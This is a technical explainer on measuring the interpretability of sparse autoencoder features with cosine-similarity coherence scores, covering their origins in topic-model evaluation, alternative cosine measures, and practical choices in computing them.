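# Cosine similarity as a proxy for the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features, and where it misleads

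## Dictionary features and why a cheap score for them is wanted

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of another network from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers study these units, called dictionary features or simply features, to explain how the other network works. One autoencoder can have millions of features, and researchers need to find out which ones respond to something a person would recognise. A quick way to sort them is to collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, turn each text into a vector with a separate embedding model, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors to get the feature's coherence score. A high score suggests that the texts have something in common, but it doesn't establish that the feature is interpretable.

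### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the model activation, for each token. In some layers, each coordinate of this vector is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the vector neuron by neuron mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

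The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent many more properties of text. It can do so if each property has its own direction, the directions overlap a little, and only a few properties are present at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the properties must be rare, because otherwise interference between the overlapping directions would cancel the benefit. Under superposition, each neuron takes part in many directions, so it appears to respond to a jumble of properties when examined alone.

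Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation with a single on-off neuron and four equally common properties, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and splits its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. This result and failed attempts to train models whose neurons each respond to one property led them to decompose the activations of a trained model instead.

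A sparse autoencoder carries out the decomposition in two steps. Write $x$ for the model activation. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the model activation as a weighted sum:

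$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, which has length one. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which drives most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues used this method to split 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, training on 8 billion model activations. In their design, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues use the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, so each feature has a single vector.

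A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the features rarely fire together. Suppose two neurons represent three features whose decoder vectors lie 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same vectors, and the offsets are zero. The features stand for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal citations, and a token in Arabic script produces $x = (2, 0)$. Its inner products with the three vectors are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $2 \cdot (1, 0)$, which equals $x$. The first neuron alone would be a poor guide to the theme, because its value changes for all three. If Arabic script and DNA are both present with strength 1, then $x = (0.5, 0.87)$, the encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder returns a vector of half the correct length.

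Nothing in the training objective mentions meaning. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and whether those features make sense to people is something to check afterwards, usually by reading the text on which they fire. The tokens on which a feature fires, with or without the surrounding text, are its activating contexts, and the $k$ contexts with the highest activation are its top-k. (Some autoencoders have "TopK" in their name. There $k$ is the number of features that may fire on one token, which is an unrelated quantity.)

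A feature's top-k examples can look different from the full set of tokens that activate it. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic script accounts for only 25% of the tokens with the weakest activations, but 98% of those with activations above 5. Someone who reads only the top-k sees an almost pure Arabic-script feature, though about a fifth of all its activating tokens are something else. The feature is still far cleaner than any neuron in the same model. When they searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found only one neuron with one such example.

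### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the inner product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity between $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ is 0.

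Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, because it divides by them. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(30, 40)$ have a similarity of exactly 1. In the three-feature example, tokens at $(2, 0)$ and $(20, 0)$ also have a similarity of 1, although the Arabic-script feature fires ten times as strongly on the second as on the first.

### What "interpretable" can mean

People who call a feature interpretable may mean that they can name its theme. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), a study of language models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes, uses the term this way. Under its definition, the tokens that strongly activate a feature should be related, and the concept behind them should be easy to identify.

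They may also mean that they can tell activating from non-activating text, whether or not they can put the difference into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025) defend this weaker requirement in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, arguing that an intuitive grasp is enough if it lets a person sort the examples correctly. They object that requiring a written explanation assumes every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a short sentence.

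In a third sense, a feature is interpretable if a written explanation predicts its activations. Bills and colleagues introduced the standard automated procedure for testing this in 2023, for neurons. A language model writes a description based on samples of text on which the feature fires. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) calls this simulation and proposes variants that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Embedding scoring uses an embedding model instead of a language model as judge,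 and checks whether the explanation lies closer to activating than to non-activating passages in the embedding space.

A feature can be interpretable in one of the three senses but not in another. Cunningham and colleagues report explanations and simulation scores for the first five features of one dictionary. The highest score, 0.57, belongs to a feature whose explanation lists the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns, so an explanation can predict a feature's activity usefully even when the feature has no single theme. Another feature has a theme that is easy to name, legal terms and court cases, but scores only 0.19. Such a low score is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the feature or with its explanation. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the top activating contexts are concise but miss much of the weaker activity, while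 explanations written from the whole range of activations can be too broad to be useful.

The coherence score uses no explanation, so it cannot measure how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations. It also uses no non-activating text, so by itself it does not show that anyone could tell activating text from non-activating text. For example, a feature might fire on a handful of news reports but not on thousands of similar ones. The score comes closest to measuring whether a person can name a feature's theme, but it bears only on a precondition, which is that the feature's top contexts share a theme. If they do, and the outside embedder registers that kind of theme, their vectors should lie close together, though a person might still be unable to say what the theme is.

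All three senses concern the text that goes into the model. Some features are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that leads the model to produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Methods that compare activating contexts are not designed to find such an effect.

### What the alternatives cost

Machine-learning researchers can usually tell whether a method works from one number, such as the error on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for sparse autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory. A measure based on total information did not track how interpretable the features seemed, and they relied instead on a mixture of indicators, including manual inspection.

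Manual inspection does not scale to large dictionaries. To evaluate an earlier sparse autoencoder in *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) collected three answers from crowdworkers for each of 1,800 units, or 5,400 in total. At three answers per feature, the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues would require nearly 400,000 answers, and they trained dozens of dictionaries. Specialised text is harder still to evaluate because crowdworkers cannot judge it. Wu and colleagues say they want an automatic proxy because licensed physicians are scarce.

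Language models are cheaper judges, but the bill grows with the number of features. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 contexts each, given explanations that already exist:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
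| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 tokens per feature and would cost around $50 for the same 100,000 features, because it calls only an embedding model. The dollar figures are based on 2024 models and will be out of date, but the token counts should stay accurate for longer. A coherence score also saves the cost of generating an explanation first. The embedding model can be very small for a language model. Paulo and Belrose used one with 22 million parameters for a related cosine-based score. These low costs let a researcher score every feature of every dictionary in a training sweep, which would be very expensive with a large model as judge.

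### Where the idea comes from

The score predates dictionary features and goes back to topic models, statistical programs that extract themes from large collections of documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and people interpret it by reading its ten or so most probable words. Developers first judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents. In 2009 Chang and colleagues asked people to spot an unrelated word planted among a topic's top words, and found that the models with better predictions had less coherent topics. But tests with people were slow and expensive. (They still are, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) lists the cost of annotation among the main obstacles to such tests.) In 2010 Newman and colleagues therefore defined a topic's coherence as the average relatedness of pairs of its top words. They estimated relatedness from how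 often the words occur near each other in Wikipedia.

In 2013 Aletras and Stevenson, in *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics*, put vectors in place of the direct co-occurrence statistic. They represented each word by the words that tend to appear around it and averaged the cosines over all pairs of the $n$ top words:

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

The coherence score is this measure with activating contexts in place of the words and a modern embedder in place of the co-occurrence vectors. Aletras and Stevenson tested the original on 300 topics that people had rated from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). Their data included a coherent topic beginning "oil, louisiana, coast, gulf" and a junk topic beginning "privacy, andrews, elli, alexander". In the best setting, the rank correlation with the human ratings was between 0.76 and 0.80 across three document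 collections. *A study of word embedding models for measuring topic coherence* (Couto, Parapar and Losada, 2026) compared seven embedding models and found that measures based on them were as good as co-occurrence measures, and often better.

Subramanian and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to turn 300-dimensional word vectors into 1,000 sparse units, and chose the training settings that scored highest on an automatic measure of topic coherence. Because high coherence came with worse reconstruction, they also capped the reconstruction error. They then tested the units with crowdworkers, who had to find the one word in five that did not belong. The crowdworkers succeeded for 68% or 75% of the units, depending on the word vectors used, compared with 23% or 26% for the coordinates of the original vectors. Guessing would give 20%.

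Topic modelling researchers later stopped checking their scores against human judgement. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed forty papers on neural topic models that claimed better coherence and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them. The papers relied on correlations that earlier researchers had established for an older kind of model. When Hoyle and colleagues ran the human tests, the automatic measure ranked some models above others where human judges found no winner. They had a theoretical reason to expect problems, because neural topic models often build on word vectors that are mathematically close to the co-occurrence statistic in the measure. A model can therefore score well without explaining the documents any better to a reader. Moving from lists of words to the activating contexts of dictionary features is a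 larger change than moving from older topic models to neural ones, so a correlation of 0.8 on topics is no evidence about features until someone has compared the score with human judgements of the features themselves.

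## Which vectors are compared

The phrase "cosine similarity between a feature and its contexts" can refer to at least three calculations, and papers on sparse autoencoders use all of them. The coherence score compares a feature's activating contexts with each other, using an outside embedding model. Another calculation compares the feature's encoder or decoder vector with the model activations on which the feature fires. Other measures use the model's vocabulary. They compare the feature's vector with token embeddings, or compare the tokens that the feature makes more likely with each other. The same feature can have a cosine near 1 by one calculation and near 0.1 by another.

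### Contexts compared with each other

Let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the top-k contexts of feature $i$, and let $E$ be the outside embedder. The coherence score is

$$C_i = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{a<b} \cos\big(E(c_a), E(c_b)\big)$$

A high score means the embedder places the contexts close together. Wu and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "atrial fibrillation" and its abbreviations "afib" and "a fib". The score is close to 1, even though the surrounding notes mention bleeding, strokes and breast cancer, because Wu and colleagues embed the activating tokens, which all name the same heart condition.

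The feature's own vectors affect the coherence score only by determining which texts enter the top-k, so the score can be computed for anything that ranks texts. Wu and colleagues also compute it for principal components, random directions and the diagnosis codes of a supervised model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts the score to images. Features differ in how specialised they are, which makes it hard to choose one $k$ for all of them. The paper therefore uses every image in a large set and weights each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature. If $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, and $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weighted average is

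$$\frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. For a feature that fires on 1% of the images, this would cap the score at about 0.0001. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00 for sparse features, which only make sense if the denominator is the sum of the weights.

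Contexts can also be compared without an outside embedder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) represents each input by the set of dictionary features that fire on it. In the paper's default setting, the similarity of two inputs is the number of features they share divided by the number that fire on either. If wings, beak, feathers and sky fire on one photograph, and wings, beak, feathers and branch fire on another, they share three features out of five, for a similarity of 0.6. This measure isn't limited by what an embedding model can represent, but it evaluates the dictionary using the dictionary's own features, so several features that always fire together on the same meaningless pattern would all score well.

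### The feature's vector compared with the model activation

The cosine between a feature's own vector and a model activation is called alignment here. It is easy to mistake for evidence of interpretability, because strongly activating contexts tend to have high alignment. But this follows from the way the encoder works. Write $w_i$ for the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ for its offset and $\theta$ for the angle between $w_i$ and the centred model activation $x - b_d$. An inner product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine, so the encoder equation becomes

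$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert x - b_d \rVert \cos\theta + b_i\big)$$

For any one feature, $\lVert w_i \rVert$ and $b_i$ are fixed, so ranking tokens by activation or by cosine gives the same order when their centred activations have the same length. Someone who selects the contexts with the highest activation and then reports their high alignment with the feature has largely measured the same quantity twice. A feature that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations will have its highest alignment with those three kinds of text.

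Nor does a low alignment show that anything is wrong. Suppose 50 features are active on a token, all with strength $a$, and their decoder vectors $d_1, \dots, d_{50}$ have length one and are mutually perpendicular. To keep the example simple, let the offsets be zero and let each encoder vector equal the corresponding decoder vector. Then

$$x = a \sum_{j=1}^{50} d_j, \qquad \lVert x \rVert = a\sqrt{50}, \qquad \cos(d_i, x) = \frac{a}{a\sqrt{50}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.14$$

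Each of the 50 active features has an alignment of 0.14 with the model activation, regardless of its theme or whether it has one. The alignment is this low even though the reconstruction is perfect. It would be 0.32 with 10 active features and 0.07 with 200. A difference in average alignment between two dictionaries may therefore show only that one uses fewer features per token.

When the strengths differ, the cosine for feature $i$ is $f_i / \sqrt{\sum_j f_j^2}$. If one feature in the example is five times as strong as the other 49, its cosine rises from 0.14 to 0.58 and theirs fall to 0.12. The cosine therefore indicates how large a share of the model activation the feature accounts for. Even 0.14 is far from zero compared with the cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which typically have a size of around 0.016.

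Alignment is a poor measure of how similar the contexts are to each other. Suppose two tokens from the example share feature $i$ but none of their other 49 active features, and all the features are again perpendicular. Each token has an alignment of 0.14 with the feature, but the cosine between the two model activations is only 1/50, or 0.02. The tokens might come from texts on the same subject or from texts with nothing else in common.

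The link between activation and alignment also appears in trained autoencoders. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) added a lookup table that supplies a basic reconstruction for each token, leaving the dictionary features to represent what the context adds. On layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small, they found that stronger activations went with a higher cosine between the model activation and the encoder vector. They attribute this to the encoder's arithmetic and infer that a weak activation probably means the feature has not detected anything. They recommend setting a minimum activation before judging a feature, which fits the Arabic-script feature described earlier, whose weakest activations fell mostly on other text. The advice is sensible for choosing contexts, but it doesn't help establish whether the strongest contexts share a theme.

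A high cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can be a bad sign. Dooms and Wilhelm started training with each feature's two vectors pointing the same way. After training, one group of features still had a cosine of about 0.9 because their vectors had barely moved. These were almost exactly the features that never fired strongly.

In autoencoders whose encoder and decoder vectors can differ, a paper that reports alignment has to state which vector it uses. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine between the two vectors in publicly available dictionaries. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below Gemma's at every depth. A feature's encoder alignment can therefore differ considerably from its decoder alignment.

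The encoder equation also contains the length of the model activation, so a token can activate a feature more strongly than a better-aligned token does. Suppose $\lVert w_i \rVert = 1$ and $b_i = 0$. A token whose centred activation has length 100 and a cosine of 0.1 with the feature gives a feature activation of 10, while a token with length 30 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 9. A list of the top-k contexts would therefore put the worse-aligned token first.

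Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a flaw in the usual encoder. Many language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer's components use it, so the length has little effect on what the model computes. When Naihin and Stambler exchanged the directions of two tokens' activations, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they exchanged the lengths. They replaced the encoder's inner product with

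$$s_i(x) = C\, \lVert x - b_d \rVert^{\alpha} \cos\theta + b_i$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are learned. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary encoder, up to a scale factor, and $\alpha = 0$ gives a pure cosine. On the language model Qwen3-8B, training settled on an $\alpha$ of about 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.26$ and $C = 1$, the two tokens in the example score 0.33 and 0.73, so the better-aligned one now comes first.

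Naihin and Stambler then tested how well a single feature could predict a labelled property of a text, such as its language. Average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 66.7% with the ordinary encoder to 81.3% with the cosine version, at equal reconstruction quality. They attribute most of the gain to features that the ordinary dictionary lacked. Of the ordinary dictionary's 64,450 live features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary. For those features, 86% of activations occurred on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. They acknowledge that those features may carry information that the eight tasks do not test.

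The change in the encoder also produced features that corresponded more closely to the tested concepts, but it did not make a typical feature easier to describe. In an explanation-based test that used a language model to judge 1,000 features from each dictionary, 20.1% of the ordinary features counted as interpretable, against 19.2% of those with individual exponents and 21.3% of those with a shared one. The cosine encoder's advantage in prediction had exceptions. The ordinary encoder did better on sentiment by 3.5 percentage points, and the cosine encoder lost its lead in the deep layers of three models that use an older kind of rescaling. These results matter for coherence scores because a feature's top-k items may rank highly partly because their vectors are long.

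### The feature compared with the vocabulary

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and uses these vectors to represent the input. It uses an unembedding matrix to turn its final activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A feature's vectors have the same number of dimensions as the embeddings, so researchers can compare the two directly without running the model or collecting text that activates the feature.

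The obvious method is to list the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with the feature's vector. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (mwatkins, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the tokens closest to the centroid, the mean of all token embeddings, are close to every vector. As a result, the list of the 100 nearest tokens is much the same, and in nearly the same order, for any feature.

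He attributes this to a quirk of high-dimensional geometry, but a simpler explanation accounts for much of it. Write each embedding as the mean $\mu$ plus a remainder $r_t$, and suppose that the vector $v$ has a positive component along $\mu$. A token with a tiny remainder has a cosine with $v$ of about $\cos(v, \mu)$. For a token with a large remainder unrelated to $v$, the inner product with $v$ is about the same, but the embedding is longer, so the cosine is lower. Tokens near $\mu$ therefore have a higher cosine with $v$ than every token whose remainder doesn't point clearly towards $v$. They cannot be close to every vector, since reversing $v$ changes the sign of all its cosines and turns the nearest tokens into the farthest.

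To remove these tokens from the lists, mwatkins ranks by a ratio of cosine distances, where the distance is 1 minus the cosine:

$$\frac{\big(1 - \cos(v, e_t)\big)^m}{1 - \cos(\mu, e_t)}$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, and the user chooses the exponent $m$. Small values come first. A token near the centroid has a tiny denominator, so its ratio is large and it drops down the list. Three dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let the mean embedding be $(1, 0, 0)$, let the feature's vector be $(1, 0.5, 0)$, and set $m = 1$:

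| Token | Embedding | Distance from feature | Distance from mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centroid | (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.110 | 0.005 | 22.2 |
| Related to the feature | (1, 1, 1) | 0.225 | 0.423 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated to the feature | (1, −1, 1) | 0.742 | 0.423 | 1.76 |

Ranking tokens by plain cosine similarity puts the token near the centroid first, even though it has no component in the direction that distinguishes the feature from the mean. Ranking by the ratio puts the related token first.

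With this correction, mwatkins obtained good lists for some features of Gemma-2B. The list for a layer 0 feature that fires on the letters "de" contained tokens with "de" in them, and the list for another layer 0 feature included the words for December in Russian, Arabic and Polish. The method worked less well for a layer 10 feature that fires on years written as numbers, including in dates and date ranges. Its list contained "years", "decades", "historic" and "classic" but no numerals. A commenter on the post, eggsyntax, suggested that the feature responds to a number only where the context makes it likely to be a year, so the bare token "94" need not lie near the feature's vector. mwatkins agreed that the loss of context is a serious drawback of the method.

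High alignment with a token embedding is therefore good evidence that a feature detects that token, especially in early layers. A feature with low alignment to every token may still have a clear theme that depends on context. The lists also need adjustment by hand, because the best exponent, scaling and choice of encoder or decoder vector vary by feature. A list produced by trying settings until it looks relevant may hint at the feature's theme, but it can't be used to rank features.

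Liu and Deng avoid making hand adjustments for each feature by comparing tokens with each other. They apply the model's final rescaling step to the feature's decoder vector and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token a score for how strongly the feature promotes it as the next token. They also multiply the encoder vector by the input embeddings to find the tokens most likely to activate the feature. In each case, they take the ten highest-scoring tokens and average the cosines between all pairs of their embeddings.

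This score uses the same formula as the coherence score with $k = 10$. It compares single tokens that the feature's weights promote, whereas the coherence score compares texts on which the feature fired. The token embeddings come from the model under study rather than an outside embedder. A high value shows that the model represents the promoted tokens as similar.

Liu and Deng tried 23 candidate metrics and kept three that were only moderately correlated with each other: the cosine average, Levenshtein similarity and entropy. Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the tokens by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another. Entropy is calculated from the 100 highest token scores and is low when the feature favours a few tokens much more than the rest. Two features at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B show why the cosine average was not enough alone. One promotes "freezer",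 "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" and has a cosine average of 0.42. The other promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and similar fragments and has a higher average of 0.48.

None of the metrics has a natural cut-off. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and call a feature semantic if it passes all three tests. They then used the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge whether a feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the classification in about 92% of cases, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three. Llama was also given only the token list, so its answers don't show whether the contexts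 that activate a feature have a theme.

Liu and Deng used ablation to test whether the promoted tokens were related to the model's behaviour. For each of up to 100 semantic features per layer, they took the text that activated the feature most strongly, set the feature to zero and recorded the change in the logit of its top token. They repeated this with a non-semantic feature that had a decoder vector of similar length and fired at the same position. Across eight layers in each of two models, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

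That comparison favours the semantic feature, since its own top token was the target for both. But the semantic features also had much larger effects on the whole distribution over next tokens, which is a more neutral measure. So the promoted tokens do reflect what these features do to the output. The check applies only to decoder vectors, because setting a feature to zero removes what it adds to the activation and cannot test a prediction about which inputs make it fire.

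The share of features that pass depends heavily on the layer, and the pattern differs between models. In the two Gemma-2 models that Liu and Deng examined, about a quarter of features passed on average with the decoder vector. The share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The encoder vector gave a similar curve. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and its features have fairly similar encoder and decoder vectors, so the two methods should roughly agree.

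Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and the two methods give different results on it. With the decoder vector, almost no features passed in the first layers, but more than half passed in the last. With the encoder vector, the pass rate was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng conclude that early features in Llama mostly recognise input tokens and late ones mostly predict output tokens. A researcher who looked only at decoder vectors would class nearly every early feature as meaningless. A feature that fails both tests can still have a function. Liu and Deng also identified features that influence where the next layer directs its attention, which a list of tokens cannot show.

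In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applies the same average outside sparse autoencoders, to the main directions of variation in a model's unembedding matrix. Miyashita calls it the Vocabulary Cluster Score and computes it over the 20 highest-ranked tokens for each direction. The highest score in Gemma-2-2B, 0.88, belongs to tokens in pre-nineteenth-century English spelling, with the long s that looks like an f. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest scores, between 0.62 and 0.66, belong to groups of Korean characters that share a script but no meaning. A group of software terms in GPT-OSS-120B, including "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", scores only 0.19. Miyashita therefore treats the score as a measure of geometric closeness and reads the tokens to find out how they are similar.

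From here on, "the score" means the coherence score unless the text names another measurement.

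## Computing the score

The coherence score takes only a few lines of code to compute. The choices that affect the result most are the text, the length and number of contexts, and what the researcher compares the raw value with.

### Collecting the contexts

A researcher first runs the model and the autoencoder over a body of text and records where each feature fires most strongly. The autoencoder should not have trained on this text. A large dictionary can devote a feature to one passage that recurs in its training data, and on that data the feature's contexts would match perfectly. Wu and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 38,427 hospital notes and held out 8,750 others for evaluation.

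The score also depends on the amount of text. In 10 million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in a million has about ten contexts, so its top ten are everything it fired on. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens has 100,000 contexts, so its top ten are only 0.01% of them. Some features fire too seldom to score at all. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to vectors that summarise satellite imagery, and left out every feature that was active on fewer than 20 of the sampled locations. In one comparison, this rule kept 1,022 of the 1,024 features of one autoencoder but only 464 of another's. Averages over such different shares of the features are hard to compare, so a paper should report how many features it scored.

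The next step is to remove duplicates. Licences, menus and legal boilerplate recur in most collections of text, and one long passage can yield several overlapping windows. Each pair of identical contexts adds a cosine of 1 to the average. Suppose a feature has ten contexts, five of which are copies of one passage, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.2. Ten of the 45 pairs are identical, so the score is (10 + 35 × 0.2)/45, or 0.38. Without the copies it would be 0.2.

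De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reported overlap of this kind in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a language model to write text that activates a given feature of another model, and compared its output with the windows of ordinary text that activated the feature most. They measured repeated wording by counting the three-token sequences that two windows shared. Among windows for the same feature, 73% of pairs shared none, and a few overlapping windows from the same document accounted for most of the average count. Taking at most one window per document is a simple safeguard, which they used when selecting examples for a language model to explain.

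Removing duplicates is less straightforward when the contexts are bare tokens. It would leave a feature that fires only on the word "fibrillation" with one token and no pairs to compare, even though such a feature is among the easiest to name. It is better to remove repeated passages, keep repeated tokens, and report how many distinct tokens the top-k contains. Wu and colleagues note that the features they score as highly interpretable typically have repeating tokens.

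### What counts as one context

The embedded text can be a token, a window of text around it, or a whole sentence, and the choice determines which kinds of theme can raise the score. Wu and colleagues chose tokens, and because a tokeniser often splits a medical term into pieces, they also retrieved neighbouring tokens on which the feature fires. Their atrial-fibrillation feature would score lower if they embedded whole lines of the notes, since those lines mention other conditions too. But embedding only the token misses a theme that lies in the context, as with a feature that fires on numbers only when they are years.

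A window or sentence contains many tokens, each with its own activation, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining them into one number. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use the highest activation in the text. Benson and colleagues, who work with square patches of land 640 metres wide, average the activations over the pixels. The two rules can rank the same texts differently. If a feature fires at strength 10 on only one token of a 50-token sentence and at strength 1 on every token of another, the first sentence has the higher maximum (10 against 1) but the second has the higher mean (1 against 0.2).

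Contexts should also have similar lengths, especially when the researcher compares texts from different sources. Shortening a long window should keep the activating token. De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut each window around the token with the strongest activation. That token lay in the last 32 tokens only 56% of the time, so keeping just the end of each window would have discarded it in almost half the cases. Shortening made little difference for their generated texts, where coherence above the baseline went from 0.58 to 0.57.

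### How many contexts

The score uses one pair when $k = 2$, six pairs when $k = 4$ and 45 pairs when $k = 10$. A small $k$ makes the score of a single feature noisy, but the errors partly cancel in an average over thousands of features.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that the average over all pairs is unbiased for any number of texts, so sets of 4 and 32 texts have the same expected value and differ only in spread. This holds for random draws, such as repeated outputs from a text generator, but the top-k contexts are not drawn at random. Raising $k$ from 2 to 10 adds contexts on which the feature fires less strongly, and these tend to have less in common, as the weak activations of the Arabic-script feature showed. Scores computed with different values of $k$ are therefore not comparable, even for the same feature.

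A fixed $k$ also treats broad and narrow features alike. Ten contexts may be a small fraction of those that activate a feature for French text, but a feature for one surname may have fewer than ten strong activations, so the remaining contexts would be noise.

### Embedding and averaging

The outside embedder then turns each context into a vector. Wu and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, a Siamese encoder. During training, a Siamese encoder processes both texts of a pair with the same network and learns to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors.

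Suppose a feature has three contexts, A, B and C, with cosine similarities of 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. The score is the mean of these three values, 0.40.

The same number can be obtained without comparing any pairs. Divide each embedding by its length to get unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$, and let $u$ be their mean. Multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives $k$ terms of the form $e_a \cdot e_a$, each equal to 1, and two copies of every pairwise cosine. Since the sum is $ku$, and the pairwise cosines add up to $k(k-1)/2$ times the score $C$,

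$$k^2 \lVert u \rVert^2 = k + k(k-1)\,C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{k\lVert u \rVert^2 - 1}{k - 1}$$

In the example, $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 0.6, and (3 × 0.6 − 1)/2 is again 0.40.

For a given $k$, the score depends only on the length of the average embedding. The score is 1 when all the context embeddings point the same way, because their average then has length 1. It reaches its minimum, $-1/(k-1)$, when they cancel out and the average has length 0. This minimum is −0.11 for ten contexts, and a strongly negative score is possible only when $k$ is very small.

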